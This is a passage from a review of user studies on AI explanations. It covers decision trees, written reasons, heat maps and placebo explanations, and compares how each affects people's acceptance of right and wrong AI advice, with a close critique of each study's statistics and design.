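Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write that trees taken from trained AI systems often remain too large for people to understand reliably, and study how to cut them down. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, cite the argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a small neural network. The highway tree was the largest its source collection allowed, but the collection's designers had limited tree size to spare people effort, so its success is weak evidence of how well people would learn from trees with hundreds of checks.

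Cutting a tree short may also change the answers it gives. *ReShap* (2026), a study of agents that play video games, displays its trees cut to a depth of three, but its performance figures are for the full trees. Even a full tree can imitate its agent poorly. In a game about landing a spacecraft, one tree chose the same action as the agent in only 78% of situations.

*ReShap* also tested 50 people on a decision tree for an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Participants received values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615" and had to work out which action the tree would choose. They could answer correctly without knowing what the feature meant or anything about the game, so the test measured whether people could follow a flow chart. It didn't compare the tree with any other format.

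### Putting a tree's reasons into words

Text can also describe what would change a decision. In *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) generated sentences from trees with 38 to 47 nodes, counting both checks and end points. The basic version listed the conditions along the path to the prediction. For example, it described men of a certain age with high total cholesterol and borderline HDL cholesterol as having a high risk of heart disease.

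A second version began with the outcome the reader might have expected. In one case, a tree gave a child priority for a nursery place even though the family already had good childcare. The text first said that such children usually go on the waiting list, then explained that the parents' demanding jobs and the child's average health made priority almost certain.

Participants compared the two versions side by side. In the nursery task, 41 people preferred the version that addressed expectations in 112 comparisons and the basic one in 45. In a second task, 42 people considered whether customers would leave a phone company, and they also preferred the version that addressed expectations, by 117 to 78. In the remaining comparisons, people liked both or neither.

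The longer version had its biggest advantage over the basic one when the prediction surprised people. In the nursery task, people rated the longer version 3.61 out of 5 for helping them understand the AI's reasoning, whether or not they had guessed the outcome. The basic version scored 3.20 when they had guessed correctly and 2.66 when they had not. In the phone-company task, people preferred the longer version only when the prediction differed from their guess.

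In another experiment, 89 people took the role of a patient and chose follow-up questions about a predicted risk of heart disease. The question about which changes would lead to a different prediction ranked first when their goal was to understand the AI or change the outcome, and second when it was to keep the outcome. People evidently want to know what would change the AI's prediction, which they can see in a tree but not in a sentence about a single path.

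These results are about which explanations people liked. Maruf and colleagues did not test whether people could predict what the AI would do, and they did not show anyone a tree diagram. The preferred text was about twice as long as the alternative (roughly 60 words versus 29), but length alone is unlikely to explain the result, because people did not prefer every type of longer text.

People sometimes learn more from text than from numbers, so a tree's advantage over a paragraph does not mean that diagrams or numbers are generally better than words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn numerical feature scores into short stories. People understood the AI's reasoning much better with the stories than with the raw scores.

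A more recent comparison found little difference in understanding. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) showed 36 people models for predicting loan defaults and fraud in four forms: an equation, a rule in words, a scorecard with points, and a simple count of warning signs. With every form, people correctly answered 92% to 100% of the questions about how a given condition affected the prediction. The questions were too easy to show whether people learn more from one form than another.

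Preferences differed by profession. People in finance chose the worded rule in 57% of cases and one of the two point-based forms in 29%. AI researchers chose the point-based forms in 72% and the worded rule in 18%.

The simpler forms also made worse predictions, and participants were not told this. The forms were scored on how well they find rare cases, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.10. The loan equation scored 0.885, the worded rule 0.642 and the scorecard 0.329. The AI researchers mostly chose forms that had lost much of the model's accuracy.

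### Predicting an AI and judging its advice

The highway experiment was a fairly easy test of learning because people had the explanation to help them and had already seen the clips. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit example texts and see how a model's predictions and explanations changed. When they then predicted the model's answers to new examples, they did only slightly better than chance, and the explanations had not helped. This was true even for a linear model, which researchers usually consider easy to understand.

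Being able to predict an AI's answers is also different from being able to state its rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested both with an AI that classified graphs of measurements over time. Among people who saw fully correct explanations, 14 could state the AI's rule, but two of them still predicted fewer than 80% of its answers correctly. The study suggests that putting a rule into words may be difficult in itself, so neither test alone measures everything people have learned.

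Hase and Bansal found that explanations combining several methods received some of the highest quality ratings but did not clearly improve people's predictions.

Being able to predict perfectly what a system will do is not enough to judge its advice. In the highway experiment, one answer option was that the car would maintain its speed and crash into the car ahead. A participant could earn full marks for understanding the policy by choosing this option, but a passenger deciding whether to accept the car's plan would need to recognise that the plan was bad. When a system gives advice, the person can already see its answer and has to decide whether the reasons for it are good.

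The highway experiment did not test whether a tree helps people notice when a check makes no sense, or when the AI has applied a sensible check to a scene it misread. In the experiment by Martens and colleagues, the stories improved understanding but did not affect whether people's decisions agreed with the AI's.

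## Does the best format depend on the task?

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues report two experiments on language explanations. The explanations helped people answering verbal logic questions a great deal but made no measurable difference to people solving visual puzzles. The type of problem may not be the only reason for this difference, because the experiments also used different AI systems and differently written explanations. Other studies only partly support the idea that sentences suit verbal problems and some other format suits visual ones.

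### Visual puzzles

Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Solvers worked out the pattern and picked the missing panel from eight options. One hundred university students each attempted ten hard puzzles. Twenty of them worked alone, and the other 80 saw an AI's answer. Those 80 were split into four groups of 20. One group saw only the answer, and the other three each also saw one of three additions, which were a language explanation, a heat map, or the probability the AI assigned to each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four in every group.

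People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups with AI advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have solved 60%.

The groups differed more in how they handled wrong advice. Error recovery was 16.2% with language explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. Each group had 20 people who each received four wrong suggestions, so these rates correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The difference across all four groups was not quite significant (p = 0.055), but that test covers whether the groups differ at all, so it doesn't settle the comparison between these two. These two groups also had the highest and lowest rates, and choosing the extremes after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the difference.

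Probabilities also have a built-in advantage on this measure. Someone who rejects the AI's answer and guesses among the other seven has a one in seven chance of being right. A list of probabilities shows which answer the AI rated second most likely, while a written justification of a single answer may not mention the alternatives.

The similar accuracy of the four groups is weak evidence that the formats work equally well. With 20 people per group, the study had less than a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two formats.

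Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if a simple rule had sometimes overruled the people who saw probabilities. The rule used the AI's answer when the AI's two highest probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, because acceptance of correct advice would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%. Error recovery would have fallen slightly, to 31.2%. So people did not make full use of the probabilities they saw.

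### Logic questions

In the other experiment, 80 students, 20 in each group, answered ten questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. All of them saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right and four wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
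| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People given ChatGPT-5's explanations answered significantly more questions correctly than any other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. They accepted more of the right advice and also recovered from more of the wrong advice, and greater willingness to accept advice cannot explain both.

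The error recovery result is less certain than the accuracy result because the paper reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for both. H measures how far the groups' rankings differ, and with four groups it must exceed 7.81 to be significant. Two different measures would almost never give identical values, so one value was probably copied by mistake.

An H of 22.30 fits the accuracy scores well. For recovery, if people's scores varied about as much as expected by chance over four questions, the group averages suggest an H of only about 7. To reach 22.30, nearly everyone in a group would have to have recovered from the same number of errors. The gain in accuracy is therefore well supported, but the differences in recovery may not be statistically significant.

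### What changed besides the task

The language explanations in the two experiments differed in content. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain its best choice in three or four lines. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each of the four answers. When ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong answer, its text probably still included a comment on the right one. That comment alone could have helped people recover from the error, regardless of whether the problem was verbal or visual.

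The expert explanations are another reason to doubt that the format made the difference. They were also written in sentences and covered the same questions, but people who read them scored 17 percentage points lower than those who read ChatGPT-5's. An earlier research team had adapted the explanations of correct answers from an exam guide, limiting each to two sentences, and had written the explanations of wrong answers themselves.

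In the puzzle experiment, the formats came from different AI systems. Claude supplied the answers and explanations for the language group, while DCNet, the network trained on such puzzles, supplied the answers for the groups with heat maps and probabilities. The group that saw only answers got half from each system. The researchers selected each group's puzzles according to what its AI got wrong, so the errors people had to catch may have differed too. If Claude's wrong answers looked more convincing than DCNet's, language explanations would have seemed worse than they were.

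The two models' probabilities also differed. DCNet calculated its own and often spread them across several options, which is a useful sign of doubt. ChatGPT-5 wrote a figure for each answer when the researchers asked for one, and it often gave a very high figure to a wrong answer, so displaying its figures can hardly warn anyone of a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effect of the task from the effects of the model and the explanations. To do so, a study would have to give people both kinds of task with the same explanation formats and the same AI.

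### The same formats on both kinds of task

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Graphionale*. They gave 204 people either verbal or visual puzzles and presented the AI's reasons as either text or an argument graph, a diagram with claims in boxes and arrows showing which claims support or contradict others. GPT-5.4 generated the reasons, and both formats contained the same statements. The visual puzzles were the same type as those in the Cohen study.

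Each person worked with one format and one type of puzzle. For each of 15 questions, they gave an answer, read the AI's reasons and could then change their answer. On five questions, the reasons supported a wrong answer.

The effect of format differed significantly between verbal and visual puzzles on every measure of reliance. On verbal puzzles, people given graphs accepted the AI's wrong answers 14.4 percentage points less often than people given text, and their error recovery was 12.7 points higher. This benefit came mostly from the hard questions. On visual puzzles, people given graphs did worse than those given text, with error recovery 23.3 points lower, and they rejected the AI's right answers 18.6 points more often.

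This is better evidence that the task matters, although the benefit on verbal puzzles is smaller than it first appears. The reported coefficients imply that, on these puzzles, people with graphs also rejected right answers about 3 percentage points more often. Since right answers were twice as common as wrong ones, the share of good decisions rose by only about 3 points, and this increase was not significant.

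People gave higher ratings to the format that helped them less. On a seven-point scale, their satisfaction with graphs was 0.76 points lower than with text on verbal puzzles and 0.74 points higher on visual ones. On visual puzzles, people with graphs also spent less time on each question (28.2 seconds against 36.7), which suggests that the graph made them feel they understood the problem before checking it. In the Cohen study, by contrast, the format with the highest ratings also had the highest accuracy in both tasks.

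Wang and colleagues think a graph helps when its structure matches that of the problem. A verbal puzzle is already a chain of claims, so a graph makes a missing or faulty step easier to find. For a visual puzzle, a box in the graph might contain the claim that the shapes grow from left to right, which the reader has to check against the picture. Many participants wanted marks on the picture itself, including 12 of those who had text explanations.

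The AI's errors also differed between the tasks. Before the experiment, the researchers checked a sample of the AI's reasons. False or invented facts were especially common in the visual puzzles, while wrong conclusions from valid facts were most common in the verbal ones. A graph of the argument is better suited to exposing a wrong conclusion than a false fact, so part of the apparent effect of the task may come from the kinds of mistakes the AI makes on it.

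An argument graph makes branches visible, as a decision tree does, but it is a different format from a decision-tree path or a feature map. The results do not show how either of those would have performed.

### Written reasons and highlights for tutors

If language explanations suited verbal tasks in general, they should also help people judge a short piece of writing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Knows Best?* with 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople. Participants judged whether tutors' written praise for students was effective, meaning that it praised specific effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time. They came with written reasoning, highlights on the parts of the praise that GPT-4 counted as effective, both, or neither.

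Everyone worked with every format and judged 20 pieces of praise in each. The AI was wrong on four of the 20.

| | Tutors: over-reliance | Tutors: under-reliance | Laypeople: over-reliance | Laypeople: under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 20.6% | 75.5% | 13.4% |
| Highlights | 65.4% | 20.2% | 79.2% | 9.9% |
| Written reasoning | 75.0% | 15.6% | 79.7% | 11.5% |
| Both | 71.8% | 16.0% | 83.9% | 8.3% |

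On average across all participants, written reasoning lowered under-reliance by about 3 percentage points and raised over-reliance by about 6 (p = 0.004 for each). Highlights had no significant effect on either. Neither format significantly improved accuracy, and both added several seconds to decisions that took six or seven seconds with the verdict alone.

Written reasoning mainly made people more willing to accept the advice. Based on the averages in the table, their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) was about 0.4 with or without it, while their bias (c) shifted further toward acceptance, from about −0.78 to −0.95. Text had a similar effect in the X-ray study. The result is also evidence against a rule that sentences help with verbal tasks, since judging written praise is as verbal as answering a logic question.

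Tutors accepted less of the AI's advice than laypeople did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, this caution lowered their accuracy to an average of 71.2%, compared with 74.7% for laypeople. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's advice.

Highlights had no overall effect, but the results differed between laypeople and tutors. Among laypeople, highlights raised over-reliance by about 4 points and lowered under-reliance by about 3, much like written reasoning. Among tutors, they lowered over-reliance by about 2 points and left under-reliance unchanged. Chen and colleagues report no test of whether the two groups responded differently, so the difference could be due to chance.

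The highlights may also have had little chance to expose errors. In three of its four errors, the AI judged good praise to be ineffective. GPT-4 highlighted only what it considered effective, so it may have marked little or nothing in those cases.

The over-reliance figures include mistakes people would have made anyway. On the same kinds of cases, tutors without AI gave the wrong answer 51.6% of the time and laypeople 53.6%. Showing only the AI's verdict added about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for laypeople, more than any explanation added.

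### Do highlights help when the evidence is visual?

Feature maps seem well suited to images, because the reader can see what the map marks. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 laypeople, who accepted or rejected an image classifier's labels for photographs. About half of them judged labels for everyday objects and animals, and the rest judged labels for dog breeds.

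Each person worked with one display. All displays included the classifier's confidence, and some added one of these:

- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map made by extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area that best preserves the classifier's confidence in its label;
- an object map, which marks the most conspicuous object and takes no account of the classifier;
- or the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

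The table shows how often people accepted the label on ordinary photographs, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly.

| | Objects: all labels | Objects: right | Objects: wrong | Dogs: all labels | Dogs: right | Dogs: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 62.3% | 85.6% | 39.2% | 66.7% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 64.3% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 63.0% | 86.7% | 39.7% | 73.3% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
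| Object map | 62.0% | 83.8% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Similar photographs | 63.6% | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.4% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

For everyday objects, the display hardly changed how often people accepted the AI's labels. For dogs, similar photographs and extremal perturbation raised the acceptance rate by almost 7 percentage points, mostly because people accepted more wrong labels.

Participants also judged images that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier. With these included, participants who saw similar photographs judged everyday objects correctly 76.1% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw Grad-CAM (72.6%). For dogs, they were correct 57.2% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw only the classifier's confidence (61.7%). Both tasks were entirely visual, so the difference between verbal and visual problems cannot explain why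 similar photographs helped with objects but hurt with dogs.

People's prior knowledge is a more likely explanation. If the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. If it confuses two similar breeds of dog, the photographs look like a match to anyone who doesn't know the breeds. People could check even less with the maps, because these usually marked the main object, or a large part of the dog, whether the label was right or wrong. The object map did about as well as Grad-CAM in both tasks, although it contained no information about the classifier's reasoning.

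The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues estimated results for the original collection of dog photographs, most of which the classifier labels correctly. Explanations that showed similar photographs did best, with an estimated 82.9% of decisions correct, partly because people who saw them often accepted the classifier's label.

Better examples can reduce this persuasive effect. In *PCNN* (2023), people judged whether an AI had labeled bird photographs correctly. When they saw similar photographs of only the species the AI had chosen, they accepted about 85% of the labels and judged 54.6% correctly. When they saw photographs of several likely species, they accepted about 65% and judged 64.6% correctly. The format was the same, but the second version let people compare the AI's choice with the alternatives.

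Wider research shows that feature maps rarely help people judge an image. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of these maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 that compared showing a map with giving no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition or measure, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The figures total more than 100% because one study could report several outcomes.

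The benefits depended on what people had to find out. Maps were most consistently useful when people were looking for a flaw in the AI, such as a classifier's reliance on something irrelevant in the picture. They seldom helped people decide what an image showed, and when they did, it was usually because the AI was right. Müller notes that a map shows where the AI is attending but not what it does with that information.

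A highlight can be more useful if it marks something the reader can check. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) presents a system that answers questions about images of documents and marks where it found the answer. In the developers' own evaluation, participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones and could often find the correct answer from the highlights alone. This is plausible because someone who asks for the total on an invoice can see whether the marked number is the total. Few people could check a marked area of an X-ray this way.

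Saliency maps of X-rays may also contain little information about errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined more than 300,000 decisions from each of two classifiers, using images from three sites in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest and tested whether this helped a program predict errors. Adding this measure to the classifier's own confidence improved the program's score by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one classifier, the relation between concentrated maps and correct answers reversed from one hospital to another.

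No people took part in that study, and a radiologist might notice something in a map that a single number doesn't capture. But the result gives designers a reason to test whether a map contains any sign of an error before asking people to find it.

Some tasks combine visual and verbal evidence, as in the used-car experiment, where the AI had both photographs and technical details. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its separate verdicts from the two sources agreed. People who could see that the verdicts agreed still accepted more advice. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed did not change people's decisions.

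## Do people respond to the reasons given, or to the presence of fluent text?

People respond to both, though few experiments have separated the two effects. Written explanations often make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it, as we would expect if fluent text reassured people regardless of its content. But the content can matter too. In the X-ray study, weak explanations helped people notice wrong advice.

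### How a placebo separates text from content

A *placebo explanation* is text that looks like an explanation but carries no useful information, such as "the system reached this result by analysing the applicant's data". It works like a placebo in a drug trial, a pill with no active ingredient that some patients get because taking any pill can make people feel better.

A full test needs a group that sees no text, a group that sees a placebo explanation and a group that sees a real explanation. The acceptance rates in this table are invented.

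| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 70% | 40% |
| Placebo | 78% | 48% |
| Real explanation | 82% | 40% |

The difference in acceptance between the placebo and no text is the effect of having any text. Here, text alone raises acceptance by 8 percentage points, whether the advice is right or wrong. The difference between the real explanation and the placebo is the effect of the content, which raises acceptance of right advice by 4 points and lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 8. For wrong advice, the two effects cancel out, so without the placebo group, researchers would conclude that explanations had no effect on over-reliance.

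A placebo explanation has to resemble the real one in length, tone and layout, or people may be reacting to differences in those. Some researchers write a placebo that repeats the answer or states the obvious. Others use a real explanation from a different case, which matches the style closely. But readers may notice that it doesn't fit and become more suspicious of the advice, which can make the effect of text alone look smaller than it is.

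### From a photocopier to AI advice

The idea comes from a 1978 paper by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. In their best-known experiment, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. "Because I have to make copies" doesn't justify jumping a queue, but it worked about as well as a real reason when the favour was small, and no better than giving no reason when the favour was bigger. The psychologists proposed that people consider a reason carefully only if something prompts them to.

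*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes mixed results from early tests with AI systems. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that a placebo explanation raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as a real one did. That same year, Nourani and colleagues showed heat maps from an image classifier and found that people's confidence differed depending on whether the maps were meaningful. The format may partly explain the contrast, since a heat map that highlights the wrong part of a picture looks odd, while an empty sentence can still read well.

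Shymanski and colleagues then ran their own test with 189 people, split equally into groups that received no explanation, a placebo or a real explanation. In ten practice cases, participants estimated the best age to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. After each case, everyone saw the best age and how far off they had been, and the placebo and real-explanation groups also received a text. Everyone then did ten new cases without any text.

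People who had practised with real explanations made smaller errors than those who had practised with placebos (p = 0.0025), and they earned higher accuracy bonuses than people given placebos or no text. Because the groups were the same size, the reported tests imply that people given placebos did slightly worse on average than people given no text, though that difference was not significant.

Yet people rated the placebos as satisfying as the real explanations. With 63 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or larger, so people may still have modestly preferred the real explanations. The experiment tested learning, and nobody had to accept or reject advice, so it also doesn't show whether a placebo increases over-reliance.

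### Does persuasive wording add anything?

If fluent text persuades people by itself, more forceful text might persuade them more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year, and the rest predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class.

Each participant saw a table of facts and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o in 20 cases, and learned after each one whether their own answer had been right. GPT-4o, which generated its predictions in March 2025, was right between 67% and 76% of the time, depending on the task and the wording of the request. Four groups of 80 people saw:

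- the prediction alone;
- the prediction with a neutral explanation;
- the prediction with a persuasive explanation;
- or the prediction with an explanation in the style of propaganda, including logical fallacies.

The explanations used the same facts that participants could see in the table. In one case, a student's parents had finished high school but gone no further. The persuasive and propaganda versions both predicted a pass, but the persuasive version presented the parents' education as an obstacle that the student was overcoming, while the propaganda version presented it as "a family background that values education".

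People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The test result corresponds to a rise of about 0.45 standard deviations. The persuasive version had a slightly smaller effect, which was not quite significant, and people relied on the AI even less with the propaganda version. Ordinary prose was enough to make people follow the AI more, and exaggeration may have made them suspicious.

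In an unplanned analysis, the researchers compared how people responded to right and wrong advice. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice as much as acceptance of right advice, and in some groups more. People who saw only the prediction seemed better at telling the two apart. The researchers show this pattern in a chart but report no significance test for it, so the finding is tentative and needs further study.

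Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), but the extra reliance could still have had a small effect on accuracy. The AI was usually right, so accepting 5 percentage points more of its advice would add correct decisions, but only about 2 in 100, a difference that could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

The propaganda version also made people much slower to decide, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. They may still have been reading, or weighing claims they found hard to believe. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with the persuasive version (22.5%) or the propaganda version (23.8%) than with the neutral explanation (31.2%) or the prediction alone (30.0%), but these differences were not significant.

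The study had no placebo group, so the effect of the neutral explanation could have come from its content. But the table already gave the facts, and the text added only GPT-4o's interpretation of them.

### Explanations of used-car prices

Mishra and colleagues ran the used-car experiment between June and November 2026. To test written explanations separately from the rest of the display, they showed GPT-5.1's reasons to only half of the 240 participants.

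| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 62.4% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 65.4% |

The increase was significant for right advice (p = 0.007) but not for wrong advice (p = 0.52). That alone does not show that the two effects differ, and when Mishra and colleagues tested the difference directly, it was not significant (p = 0.40). The results therefore do not show that people used the reasons to pick out the good advice.

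Based on the rates in the table, people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) was 0.27 without an explanation and 0.35 with one. Their bias (c) moved from −0.39 to −0.49, meaning they became somewhat more willing to accept advice, and that was enough to produce more correct decisions. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small improvement in judgement as well.

Showing people extra verdicts without any reasons also had this effect. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict accepted about 68% of its right advice and 56% of its wrong advice. The figures were 72% and 60% for people who also saw a written explanation, and 72% and 64% for people who instead saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details.

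Two extra labels therefore persuaded people about as much as a written explanation did. Fluent prose may be one of several additions that make advice look better supported.

### A feeling of understanding

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked whether text makes explanation charts, such as heat maps and bar charts of the factors that mattered to a model, easier to understand. In August 2026, 128 people looked at charts for seven AI systems, once with the chart alone and once with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The order varied between participants.

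After each chart, people rated on a five-point scale how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction. The text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The increases were slightly larger in an earlier run in October 2025, which had 63 people and used explanations written by GPT-4o.

These results cover only perceptions. Participants did not have to answer questions about the models, catch errors or decide whether to follow advice. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding.

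People with little experience of explanation tools gained the most. This could be because the text helped them read the charts, or because newcomers are easier to impress. Time spent on each page rose by only about 5%, which was not a significant change, even though the one explanation printed in full in the paper is about 200 words long. Many participants must have skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart.

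The text also did more than explain, because the researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The explanation of a heat map for faulty circuit boards mentioned that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This gave readers a reason to trust the system without understanding the map any better. Ratings rose most for this system and one other.

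The statistics don't show whether people responded to the reasons or to the presence of fluent text. Truss and colleagues calculated that almost all of the increase in trust went together with the increase in perceived understanding. But people gave the two ratings one after the other, and someone who liked the text may have rated both higher. A placebo text of the same length, with the same praise for the system but nothing about how to read the chart, would have helped separate these possibilities.

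### A placebo test with no people in it

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did include a placebo, but its judges were language models, not people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations for a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use, and then acted as the readers. Explanations from this set-up had scored highly for clarity and coherence in an earlier study.

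The placebo was an explanation written for a different week. The judges estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always had the input data, the importance scores and the program's track record.

| | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Placebo | 45.8% | 3.90 |

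Accuracy hardly changed. The real explanation raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), and the placebo explanation raised it by nearly as much, though that increase was not quite significant (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content.

The evidence that people respond to the presence of fluent text rather than to the reasons given is suggestive but not strong. Confidence did not differ significantly between the real explanation and the placebo (p = 0.12), but a difference may still exist. In another of the study's tests, with the same task, real explanations did not make the judges significantly more confident than the figures alone did.

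In a further test, the researchers corrupted some of the input data, which made the forecasts unreliable, and asked the judges which forecasts they could rely on. The judges caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation and only 15% with one. On normal data, however, they correctly accepted 95.0% of forecasts without an explanation and 98.3% with one.

In signal detection terms, the judges were readier to call any forecast reliable when it came with text (c moved from −1.08 to −1.58). Their ability to tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones was about the same with or without text (d′ was about 1.1 in both cases).

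It is unclear whether people would react the same way. A language model generates its confidence rating as text, and that rating may not behave like human confidence. Kenny and colleagues found that models often rank types of explanation in the same order as people do. Their test of reliance is not much help here, because each condition with an explanation also added the AI's prediction, so the test did not measure how models react to the explanation alone.

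### When text carries evidence

A written explanation can also give the reader something to check. This may be why text did so well on the logic questions, where it covered every possible answer.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. The language model Qwen2.5-14B labelled each claim true or false and was wrong half the time. Participants could open two short documents the model had used, then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

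One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the model's level of certainty. The third saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and certainty already on the screen. The researchers call this the no-explanation group, but the sentence was close to a placebo.

The reasons included quotes from the documents. For example, the model classified as false the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Its explanation quoted a document saying that "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less", and a reader could open the document and look for that sentence.

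| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The differences in acceptance were not significant, and d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups, so real reasons did not noticeably improve people's judgement or increase over-reliance. People who had the reasons opened fewer documents but judged the advice about as well. The explanations may have conveyed enough of the evidence to replace some of the reading.

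Some participants used the explanations to find mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." People also noticed when a text was empty, rating the restatement 3.32 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.80 and 3.88 for the real explanations. The Social Security placebos may have avoided such low ratings because they looked more like explanations than a single sentence did.

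Warren and colleagues plausibly suggest that access to evidence protects people from persuasive text, but every participant had the documents, so the experiment had no comparison group without them. Choosing to do more research is also an easier response to wrong advice than finding the right answer, so the results do not measure how well people recover from errors.

Putting the documents one click away on the same page probably made people more likely to open them. In the earlier studies that the researchers cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. In this study, all but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. In a pilot, people had to decide whether each claim was true. They could do that from the documents alone, and they concentrated on them so much that they neglected the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether people would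 use the AI's verdict, and added a five-minute limit per claim.

Evidence can also persuade by its appearance. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to assume that all the documents were reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess which sources were respectable, and took statistics as a sign of quality. A number in a document can reassure a reader much as a confident sentence in an explanation can.

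### Using the explanation or the evidence

The thesis that Sun, one of the researchers, submitted in July 2026 includes a later analysis of the same experiment. It compares decisions in which people used the evidence with decisions in which they did not. After each claim, participants had ticked the sources of information behind their decision.

People agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence, and 64% of the time when they said they had not (p < 0.001). For decisions made without the evidence, the source they ticked most often was the AI's explanation (59%), followed by its verdict (48%) and its certainty (40%). People were slightly more confident when they used the evidence (5.82 out of 7, compared with 5.62).

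Lower agreement is not the same as better judgement, and Sun does not report how often the decisions in each group were correct.

The researchers also did not assign people to use one source or the other. Participants who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, and one of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Doubt may have led people to both read the documents and reject the advice. The ticks are also self-reports, and someone who read a document but found the explanation sufficient might not have counted it as a source.

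## Why does a format expose errors in one study and hide them in another?

In the driving experiment, people accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with feature maps, but clinicians reading X-rays accepted it more often with sentences. The study design and the AI's error rate can't explain the difference, because in both experiments each participant used every format and the AI was wrong about 30% of the time.

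Chance could explain part of the difference in results, since the clinicians' result may not survive a correction for multiple tests. But lay people later showed the same pattern as the clinicians when judging skin photographs, so the difference is probably real. The two experiments differed in several ways that could have caused it.

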